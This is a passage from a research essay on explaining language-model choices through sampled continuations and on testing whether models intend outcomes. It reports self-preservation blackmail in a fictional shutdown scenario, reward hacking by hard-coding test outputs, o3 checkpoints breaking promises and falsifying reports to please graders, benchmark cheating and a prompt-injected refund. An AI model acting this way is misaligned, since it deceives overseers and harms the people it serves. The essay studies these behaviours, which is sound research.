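| Answers sin 2 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Gives no answer | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Tokens written | 180 | 620 | −440 |

A perfect critic would score both sentences at 0.70, but that score leaves out the information in the other rows. Substitution nearly always leads to the integral of cos u, which the student wanted to hear about, and it also carries a risk of answering sin 2.

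To define this more exactly, let φ(y) be the list of features of a finished text y, where a yes-or-no feature counts as 1 or 0. The *expected feature vector* after taking step a from prefix s is:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(y)]

The average is over all the texts the model might write after s and a, and it is estimated from the sampled continuations. The contrastive explanation for choosing a over b is ψ(s, a) − ψ(s, b).

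Averages don't show which features occur together. If half the solutions are long and half are correct, the long ones could all be correct or all be wrong. A belief map has the same weakness, but with sampled continuations we still have the texts and can count how often features occur together.

### Recovering the Q-value

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* itself suggested replacing states with concepts, and outcome features are one way to do this for text. They also bring back the belief map's consistency with the Q-values. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, then:

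R(y) = w · φ(y)

Q(s, a) = E[R(y)] = w · E[φ(y)] = w · ψ(s, a)

This works because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. It assumes that there is no discount and that any drift penalty counts as one of the features.

In the earlier case, a correct answer earns 1 and any finished answer earns a format bonus of 0.1. The weights are then 1.1 for sin 4, 0.1 for sin 2 and zero for everything else, which again gives Q-values of 0.80 and 0.77.

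A belief map matches the Q-values the agent has learned, even when those values are wrong, whereas the expected feature vector matches the policy's true Q-values. In both cases, the match does not verify entries that earn no reward, such as "Writes the integral of cos u". We trust that row because we counted how often the sampled continuations did this.

This vector is closely related to *successor features* in reinforcement learning. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that successor features separate how the environment behaves from the reward for each feature. This lets us change the weights without sampling again. For example, if a wrong answer had a reward of −1 and there were no format bonus, substitution would be worth 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, while the power series would still be worth 0.70.

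*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out two limits of successor features. Someone has to choose the features in advance and could miss something important. Successor features also let us quickly evaluate an existing policy under new weights, but this doesn't give us the best policy for those weights.

### What have resampling studies found?

Researchers have already sampled continuations this way, mostly to study uncertainty or to find the important parts of a model's reasoning.

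*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* comes closest to an expected feature vector. It represents each finished response as a vector, for example with a 1 for the chosen answer and a 0 for every other answer, and averages these vectors. The researchers had GPT-3.5 respond to 30 examples from each of seven tasks. At every position in each response, they tried up to ten likely tokens and sampled 30 continuations from each.

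In one response, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome of the sampled continuations until the model had to name an actress born on a certain date. After it wrote "Mia", the continuations converged on the wrong answer, Mia Sara. A critic could show only that the chance of success fell at this point. The share of responses with at least one such sudden change ranged from 0% on a coin-flip task to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names.

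The study also weights each continuation by its probability. For an explanation, a plain average is safer because likely continuations already appear more often in the sample.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to whole sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For each sentence in a solution, they compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept the sentence with those from 100 that replaced it, counting only replacements that differed enough in meaning. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt affected the answers more than sentences that carried out calculations.

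In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was on track to answer 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model proposed converting the number to decimal, and the share of correct continuations rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this rise, because the plan helped only once the model had carried it out.

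Bogdan and colleagues also measured how much a sentence changes the chance of a particular later sentence. For the student's integral, this measurement could show that "Let u = x²" makes "the integral of cos u" more likely to appear later.

The outcomes can be actions as well as right or wrong answers. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 responses that ended in blackmail from each of four models, sampled 100 continuations per sentence and sorted the results into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. Sentences about the model's own survival had almost no effect on the outcome, while planning sentences had a larger effect.

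Both studies summarise the change in outcomes with the KL divergence, which is again a single number that doesn't show what the new outcomes are. Suppose every continuation is correct without a certain sentence. The divergence would be the same whether adding the sentence changed 30% of the answers to sin 2 or left 30% of the continuations without an answer. The explanation needs the full list of outcomes, which the researchers had already collected.

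Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, ran a much larger study on eight models. At 13,400 points where a model had written an expression such as "wait" or "hmm", they compared continuations after it with continuations from the same point that couldn't use such expressions. These expressions raised the chance of success more in larger models. In another experiment, they inserted a cue into incorrect reasoning. Where no sampled continuation had succeeded, a relevant piece of information helped much more than a prompt to double-check.

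The 272,000 continuations are enough to estimate average effects well. But there are only eight per condition at each place, too few to explain any particular "wait". If the true success rates are near 50%, the difference between two groups of eight has a standard error of 25 percentage points. And if 10% of continuations from a prefix succeed, all eight samples would fail 43% of the time.

Lee and colleagues recorded the success rate and the entropy of the answers, but even together these don't distinguish substitution from the power series. Both succeed 70% of the time. If we count a missing answer as another answer, both also have an entropy of 0.61, because entropy depends only on how often each answer occurs, not on what the answer is.

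A continuation's other features can matter more than its answer. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) rewrote an agent's earlier reasoning and compared how much the agent reasoned afterwards. Across 172 pairs of continuations, later reasoning fell by a median of 32%.

### How many continuations do we need?

The number depends on the size of the difference we want to detect. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of continuations from each alternative is:

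n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 70% and 75%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250. More cautious versions give nearly 1,300.

| Rates to tell apart | Continuations per alternative |
|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | Fewer than 10 |
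| 30% and 0% | About 18 |
| 80% and 70% | About 290 |
| 75% and 70% | About 1,250 |

Comparing outcome features can therefore take fewer continuations than comparing success rates. About 18 continuations per sentence would probably show that substitution leads to sin 2 and the power series doesn't. The two have the same success rate, so no number of continuations would distinguish them by that measure.

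At 500 tokens per continuation, distinguishing 70% from 75% takes about 1.25 million tokens. Analysing a whole response takes more. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens, so if a typical continuation is half that long, 100 continuations per sentence come to about 30 million tokens for one solution.

We can sample fewer continuations from each sentence if the question is about how a model usually behaves. Macar and colleagues asked how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. They generated 500 responses for each version of an application, sampled one continuation from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. They found, for example, that describing the candidate as overqualified made a rejection more likely, but this method wouldn't explain one particular rejection.

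Recording many features also produces false alarms. If we test 20 independent features at the 5% level and none truly differs, the chance that at least one appears to differ is 64%. We should choose the features before sampling, or check any unexpected difference with new continuations.

### Sentences the model would not have written

If the model begins with integration by parts 25% of the time, we can sample next sentences until we have enough examples of it. But if it does so only once in a thousand times, we may want to type the sentence in ourselves.

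Macar and colleagues tested whether this matters. They inserted sentences expressing ideas such as doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning of models that were considering blackmail or whistleblowing. Some sentences were handwritten, some came from other responses, and some came from sampling the model at that exact point and keeping the sentences with the right meaning. The table shows how often the insertion had no effect on the text around it:

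| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| A different model | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| The same model in another response | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| The same model at the same point | 11.4% | 7.1% |

Sentences from the same point also changed the final outcomes much more, and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. The other sentences often seemed out of place, and the models ignored or soon overrode them.

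The same thing could happen with the integral. If we type "Integrate by parts", the model might reply, "Wait, substitution is easier," and solve the problem as usual. We would see almost no difference in outcomes and wrongly conclude that the choice of method hardly matters. When the model would almost never write the alternative itself, it is more accurate to explain its choice by saying that it was unlikely to pick that alternative.

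*CausalFlow* (2026) uses another language model to suggest corrections to a step in an agent's failed run, then reruns the later steps. It counts the step as responsible for the failure if any of the suggestions leads to success. This is useful for finding repairs, but luck can make a harmless step look responsible. If each rerun has a 20% chance of success regardless of the suggestion, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five reruns will succeed.

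### Steps that return and mistakes that disappear

Suppose we replace "Let u = x²" with integration by parts, and the model tries that for a page without success, then makes the substitution anyway. The final answers may be much the same as in continuations from the original step. Both sets of continuations accurately forecast what follows, because the model's tendency to return to substitution is part of what follows. But similar answers don't show that the solution didn't need substitution.

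Bogdan and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't formally examined this kind of correction. In the later study, Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to remove an idea before it stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation stopped reappearing after one to four removals, the fewest of any category. They then measured each sentence's effect using only continuations in which its idea never reappeared. Planning sentences stood out by this measure, whereas the simpler measure had shown little difference between categories.

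*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) warns that selecting continuations by their later actions changes the question and can bias the estimate. In our example, the continuations that never return to substitution may be mostly those in which integration by parts happened to go well, so using only these would make substitution look less valuable than it is. We should therefore keep every continuation when estimating what a step leads to. Whether the solution needs the step is a separate question, and answering it requires blocking the idea throughout each continuation.

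### Choosing the settings and the features

The continuations need to be sampled at the same temperature as the original response, because a different temperature can change the explanation. Suppose all the sin 2 answers come from one token, where the model writes the correct limit, 4, with probability 0.70 and the wrong limit, 2, with probability 0.30. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would change these probabilities to 0.84 and 0.16. At a temperature of zero, the model would always write 4, and the explanation would no longer show the risk of sin 2.

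We also need to choose and measure the features carefully. If we record only whether the answer is correct, we learn only the success rate. Measuring more interesting features often requires a second language model to read each text, as in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* and *Thought Branches*, and that model makes errors. If it correctly identifies 90% of the texts that have a feature and 90% of those that don't, a true difference of 30 percentage points will be measured as 24. If it makes more errors after one step than after the other, it can also create a difference that isn't there.

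### Agents that use tools

An agent's continuation depends on what its tools return, so we have to restore the environment as well as the text. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) saves the exact state before each step, then redoes the step and lets the agent continue. In the main example, a customer message with hidden instructions leads a support agent to issue a refund. The aim is to find the earlier step where the agent decided on the refund.

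The demonstrations use simulated tools that give reproducible results, and Shah leaves out real tools with side effects. An explanation from such a test describes what the agent would do with the simulated tools, which might never time out or return an unexpected error.

Shah also identifies a problem with comparing the reruns to the original run. When we redo an early step, the agent also makes all its later choices again, so even an irrelevant step seems to change the outcome. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, gives a worst-case example. An imaginary agent makes four random choices, each 0 or 1. Two of them, the retrieval and the tool call, each contribute half of the outcome, and the tool call copies the retrieval 90% of the time. The other two choices affect nothing. In the original run, the retrieval and the tool call were both 1, so the outcome was 1.

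The table compares Mahale's results with what our procedure would give, which we can work out from the same rules:

| Step | Average after redoing the step, minus the original outcome | Average after choosing 1, minus average after choosing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant choice | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | +0.90 |
| Irrelevant choice | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | +0.50 |

In the middle column, the first irrelevant choice looks as important as the retrieval. Redoing either one gives an average outcome of 0.5, which is lower than the original run's outcome of 1 mainly because that run was lucky. Our procedure avoids this by comparing two averages, so luck in later steps affects both equally.

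Mahale's remedy is to reuse the original run's random numbers in the later steps. The irrelevant choices then have an effect of exactly zero, but in about one run in ten the retrieval does too, because its direct effect and its effect through the tool call cancel out. This method suits the question of what a step changed in a particular run. An explanation by expected outcome needs the averages, because it describes what was likely when the agent chose, before the later steps were known.

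### Could a trained head replace the sampling?

Sampling is slow, so developers might prefer to train a head that predicts the features directly. It would resemble a value head but have one output per feature. Its target for each prefix would be the features of the text that followed, rather than the reward.

In a simple case, such a head would have the belief map's consistency property. Suppose the feature head and the value head are both linear, take the same fixed hidden states as input, and are fitted to the same texts by ordinary least squares. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value head's prediction will equal the same weighted sum of the feature predictions, because a least-squares fit to a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the separate fits. Larger networks trained step by step would not have this guarantee.

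Several systems contain part of the idea:

- *OUTLETS* (2026) trains a head to predict how many tokens remain in a response, which is one outcome feature.
- *Divergent Paths* (2026) predicts from an unfinished run whether an agent will succeed. When it stopped runs early on forecasts at least 80% confident, about three-quarters of those forecasts were right.
- *LightMTP* (2026) describes Future Summary Prediction, in which a head predicts a compact summary of the whole continuation. In the version it reproduces, the summary is another network's hidden state, which a person can't read, and the continuations come from the training corpus instead of the model's own writing.
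- *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) describes models that predict from a partial text how likely the finished text is to have a desired attribute. Developers use these predictions to steer the writing. It notes that sampling gives noisy estimates, especially for rare attributes.

Outside text, *Learning to Fold* (2026) comes closer. It describes a clothes-folding robot with a prediction head that takes the robot's planned movements and predicts where key points on the garment will be 30 video frames later. The head also predicts how much better or worse the attempt will end given those movements. Its output therefore combines a value with a description of the expected result.

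There seems to be no published work that trains a head alongside an RL-fine-tuned language model to predict several readable outcomes and uses those predictions to explain the model's choices. It would be worth trying, but the head would probably have the same trouble as a critic. Critics do little better than chance at judging individual steps, and the head, like a critic, would learn from only one continuation of most prefixes.

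Any such head would need to be checked against sampled continuations. *TRACER* (2026) does this kind of check on a model that predicts how an agent's later costs depend on how much of each tool's output the agent keeps. The researchers replayed the agent from saved snapshots, changing that amount for one tool at a time. The predicted and measured differences in cost had a rank correlation of 0.66, and the model predicted the direction of the difference correctly 84% of the time. That is good enough to pick out promising steps, which researchers could then test by sampling.

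### Tendencies and expectations

Sampled continuations show what the model tends to bring about, which may differ from anything it represented when it wrote the step. After "Let u = x²", 30% of continuations end with sin 2 because the model doesn't change the upper limit. It probably didn't predict this mistake. The research assistant's search tool now fails half the time, so its continuations contain many failed searches, even though it learned in training that searching works.

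*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* suggests that language models may often generate text without planning ahead. A person who said that Billy woke up in a "hole" but meant "hotel" would correct the slip, while a language model might continue with a story about a hole. If models don't plan ahead, an outcome sampled after a word may not have been planned before it. Sudden changes in the sampled outcomes don't prove a lack of planning, however, since a model could represent two possible endings without being committed to either.

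Looking inside the model doesn't easily settle whether it anticipates what a step will lead to. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites evidence that hidden states contain information about correct continuations the model didn't write. It notes that the model might have worked out the consequences of those continuations, but that it might have encoded only how the task works, or the probe might have learned to reconstruct the missing information itself. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) simply assumes that a model has anticipated its later reasoning when it writes a step.

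Sampling can't test that assumption. One model might write "Let u = x²" to reach the integral of cos u, and another might write it because the step is common in textbooks, yet both could produce exactly the same continuations.

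## When is an expected outcome also an intended one?

Suppose the model integrates 2x·cos(x²) from 0 to 2 carefully, checking the limits before it answers. Careful solutions tend to be long, so sampled continuations would likely be both correct and long. The model may have been aiming only for a correct answer, in which case the length was a side effect.

### A test for side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention in a way that separates aims from side effects. An agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if a different action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it.

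In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it, even though he knew it would burn.

Now take a careful answer, which is 600 tokens long and correct 90% of the time, and a quick one, which is 200 tokens long and correct 60% of the time. The table shows how good each is for a model that cares only about being correct and for one that cares only about writing more than 500 tokens (the numbers are invented):

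| Option | Cares about correctness | Cares about length |
|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 0.90 | 1 |
| Quick answer | 0.60 | 0 |
| Quick answer, but guaranteed to be as long | 0.60 | 1 |
| Quick answer, but guaranteed to be correct as often | 0.90 | 0 |

One model cares about length and the other about correctness. Both expect the same outcomes and choose the careful answer, and their continuations could be identical, but they intend different outcomes. If the quick answer were guaranteed to be as long as the careful one, it would be just as good for the first model but not for the second. If it were guaranteed to be correct instead, it would be just as good only for the second model.

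More formally, suppose the agent follows policy π and its utility is U. The agent intends an outcome if there is an alternative policy π′ such that:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the outcome fixed at what π would have produced]

Sometimes no single outcome is enough to explain a model's choice. Suppose a third model values correctness at 1 and length at 0.1. The careful answer is worth 1.0 to it and the quick one 0.6. Guaranteeing length raises the quick answer's value to 0.7, guaranteeing correctness raises it to 0.9, and only guaranteeing both raises it to 1.0. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good as the chosen answer, and they count every outcome in that set as intended.

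The definition also covers means to an end. If a robot has to get coffee beans before it can make coffee, it intends to get the beans. Likewise, if the model chose substitution because it would lead to the integral of cos u and from there to the right answer, it intended to reach that integral. This intention answers the student's question. The model didn't intend to end with sin 2, although 30% of continuations do, because no other method would become more attractive if it were guaranteed to end that way.

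An agent's intentions depend on its beliefs, and it can intend an outcome that often fails to happen. The research assistant may still be searching in order to find the article, even though its search tool now fails half the time.

### A reward-hacking case

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a program that fails its tests. A real repair would pass the tests 40% of the time, while hard-coding the outputs they check for would pass 95% of the time. The agent hard-codes the outputs, so the tests pass but the program stays broken.

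For an agent that wanted the tests to pass, a real repair would be just as good as the change it made if the repair were guaranteed to pass them as often. Guaranteeing that the repair would also leave the program broken would not make it any better. So this agent intended the tests to pass, and the broken program was a side effect.

An agent that had only learned to hard-code answers whenever it sees a failing test would still do so despite the guarantee. An agent that is indifferent between repairing the code and hard-coding the answer might also still hard-code, so a practical test should make the repair slightly more likely to pass than the hard-coded answer.

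### Testing intentions from behavior

We rarely know a model's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version of the definition. Researchers fix an outcome so that the agent's actions can't affect it, then see whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting as it did before.

They apply this to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of one agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in varied places went to the coin instead. On the original levels, both agents would run right and collect the coin, so we couldn't distinguish them by their expected outcomes.

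The language-model demonstrations use GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the researchers added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. The researchers take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek medical help.

In another demonstration, the researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit and kept trying if the user said "apple", but stopped if the user had already said "banana". When the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered towards "monkey" first and changed its approach once the user had said it.

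The last case is a problem for the method. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the behavioral definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the mention made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence changed more than the outcome it was supposed to guarantee, which was that the user knew how to make C-4.

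The same thing could happen with the integral. If we add to the prompt that the problem reduces to the integral of cos u from 0 to 4, the model will probably skip the substitution. But a model that substitutes only because textbooks do would probably skip it too, since the problem no longer looks like one where textbooks substitute.

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioral definition could apply to a very broad range of systems. They prove that it matches the original definition if the agent always makes the best choice after any change to its environment and departs from its alternative only when doing so is strictly better. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough to these conditions for the result to apply approximately, but also say it is unclear how far language models meet them.

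### Changing what a model believes

A cleaner test would leave the prompt alone and change only what the model believes its actions will lead to. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this to find out whether models act to please the *grader*, the automated process that scores their work. Their method has four steps:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which imply that the grader rewards one kind of behavior and that someone else, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
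2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and compare what they do.

For a behavior f, such as using single quotes in code, the result is:

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

A positive gap means the model favors what the grader wants. The documents describe only what people or graders want, because a model that read about other models using single quotes might simply copy them.

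The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may suspect that such a prompt is a test. In one of their examples, a model decided to follow the user's preference because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers also gave users the opposite preference because a model that learns only that graders like single quotes might reasonably infer that users like them too.

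They applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve its o3 model's capabilities, without safety training. They began with three harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the documents set graders against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the corresponding gap changed much less. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

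They then tried something more serious. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
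|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shifted in the opposite direction. The late checkpoint mostly stopped breaking its promise once it believed the grader wouldn't reward breaking it, so it had probably been doing so partly to get the grader's approval. The results were similar in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

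This is much better evidence of intention than a critic's score or a set of continuations, because the researchers changed an expected outcome and the choice changed with it. However, while the increase was clear on short Python problems and the promise task, it was smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks, possibly because the models often failed to recall the documents on those tasks. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents also reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general.

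The method also can't show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect another goal, for example by avoiding further training that would change it.

The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3 and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Its training differs from o3's in many ways, so the failed replication doesn't undermine the o3 result, but it suggests that rewarding correct answers won't always make a model seek reward.

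### Does training on reward produce an aim at all?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that we shouldn't expect reinforcement learning to produce an agent that aims at reward. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and the agent need not represent reward at all. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives the example of a circuit that makes an AI more likely to grab trash when trash is nearby. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit, and the AI grabs more trash without expecting reward.

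Training can also strengthen traits that nobody rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If each response's probability is multiplied by a growth factor w, and z is some trait of the response, then:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and average 600 tokens, and the other half are wrong and average 400. An update multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8. These growth factors average 1 and their covariance with length is 20, so the average length rises from 500 tokens to 520, although the reward did not depend on length. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in models trained with GRPO.

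What a model can learn through reinforcement learning depends on what it already does. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models had to decide when to stop using a key, which usually worked, and switch to a hammer. When the switch appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions in the text they were first trained on, models learned to make it in 9 of 10 training runs with small groups of samples, and training closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rarer, reinforcement learning reduced the already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because the models kept earning rewards with the key and hardly ever tried the hammer.

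This fits the possibility that "let u = x²" is mainly a textbook habit. The model would have learned the habit from text, and training would have made it more common because it often led to correct answers. In that case, an explanation that began "the model expected" would be wrong, even if substitution was the better choice.

The argument for the other side starts from the same mechanism. If training strengthens whatever leads to reward, it can also strengthen reasoning about how to get reward. Redwood Research defines a *motivation* as a pattern in the network that favors actions it believes will lead to a particular result. Training will strengthen a reward-seeking motivation whenever its beliefs about which actions earn reward are right.

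*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reasoning about what the grader will reward wins out over simpler habits. Its hypothesis is that varied training favors this reasoning because it can work on nearly all tasks, whereas a habit such as hard-coding test outputs works only on some. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. Plotting the initial frequency of reward-seeking against the variety of training, both on logarithmic scales, gives a nearly straight boundary between the cases where reward-seeking comes to dominate and those where it doesn't.

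Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops this into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test claims they previously debated. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers report that the framework held up in experiments with several training setups and models.

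The framework is useful here because a trait can be either a habit or an aim. But if we find that training made substitution more common, we still don't know whether the training strengthened a habit or an aim.

Further evidence comes from a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on its most flawed environments, where cheating was often rewarded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that didn't involve grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave in these other ways by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. A general habit of misbehaving wouldn't depend on a grader, but a habit triggered by seeing one would, so this is weaker evidence of an aim than the experiments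 that changed beliefs.

Another argument is that if treating a model as though it had an aim predicts its behavior well, perhaps we can talk about its intentions regardless of what is happening inside it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. Ward and colleagues take a similar position when they say that their behavioral definition suits a system better the more it acts like a rational agent.

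This seems reasonable as long as the predictions cover situations where an aim and a habit would lead to different behavior. Predicting that the model will substitute in the next textbook problem proves little, because either could produce that behavior. Several aims can also lead to the same predictions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that seeking reward is only one of a family of motivations that training would favor about equally.

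Even good behavior can be consistent with more than one aim. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a December 2026 benchmark in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. A model might rarely cheat because it cared about doing the task properly, or because it wanted reward and believed that graders punish cheating.

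The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Højmark and colleagues accept Turner's argument that reward doesn't automatically become an aim. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. Their results suggest that this happened to some degree in one model. Schoen, a co-author, cautions that o3 almost certainly wasn't trained alongside other agents, while newer models presumably are, so the finding may not describe them well.

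We can't assume that a model intended an individual step just because reinforcement learning made that step more common. We need evidence about that model and that kind of choice.

### Can the written reasoning serve as a statement of intent?

Reasoning models often write down their reasons for acting, which would be the easiest evidence to use. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, the late o3 checkpoint wrote that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an honest refusal, then made the promise and broke it. This stated reason agrees with the experiment, in which changing the model's beliefs about the grader changed how often it behaved this way.

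But we can't assume that reasoning plays any part in the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning short at each token and making the model answer immediately. If pₖ is the probability of the final answer after k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is its probability after all T tokens, then their measure of causal importance is:

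CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and increases as they differ more. If the model would give the same answer with the same confidence before writing any reasoning, CIR is zero. If the probability of the answer is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the rest, CIR is about 0.18 (using natural logarithms).

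Qwen2.5-3B was trained by reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. On tasks where CIR was close to zero, the model had in effect chosen its answer before it started to reason. Training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well on the tasks where reasoning mattered least.

They also measured whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. Its ability to do so got worse on 17 of the 40 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, which were presumably the tasks where the trained model needed to reason.

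The models were small and the puzzles fairly simple. A large reasoning model working on a hard task probably relies on its reasoning much more. The problem also seems fixable. A little supervised training on good reasoning beforehand raised both measures, as did rewarding them directly, and the direct reward didn't reduce accuracy.

Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer can't explain it, so low causal importance is a good reason to reject a stated intention. But showing that the reasoning as a whole affects the answer isn't enough to accept the intention, because a solution can depend on its algebra even if a sentence such as "I'll substitute because it gives a simple integral" has no effect. To check that sentence, we would have to replace it and resample what follows. Macar and colleagues did this for models that chose blackmail and found that statements about self-preservation had almost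 no effect on the outcome, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive.

Models can also act on aims they never write down. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of two o3 checkpoints, 30% to 32% of transcripts contained reasoning about the grader, but 39% to 42% ended in an action aimed at the grader. They also cite Anthropic's reporting on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

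Suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the model uses the representation when it acts. Evidence of this kind was missing for internal estimates of success. But this evidence concerns graders in general and wouldn't show what the model expected from a particular step.

### Testing explanations on models with known aims

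A NeurIPS reviewer of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* asked for a test of belief maps on an agent whose intent was known in advance. Such a test is still the best way to check a method meant to reveal intentions, and researchers have now done it for a few methods.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* tested whether people could identify the goals of Ms. Pac-Man agents from four kinds of explanation. Only one kind helped them do better than guessing, and they were generally overconfident. Whether they chose correctly had no clear relationship to how easy they found the explanation to understand, so people can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them.

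Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to act for that authority and kept the attempts in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those attempts so that pleasing the authority appeared to be the model's own goal, and fine-tuned the model on the edited attempts.

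The researchers' first version of the belief test failed on these models. The test changed the models' beliefs about one authority at a time, and their behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' reasoning showed why. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law prefers a certain style, concluded that the leadership would endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Without models whose aims they already knew, the researchers might have published a test that couldn't distinguish between aims.

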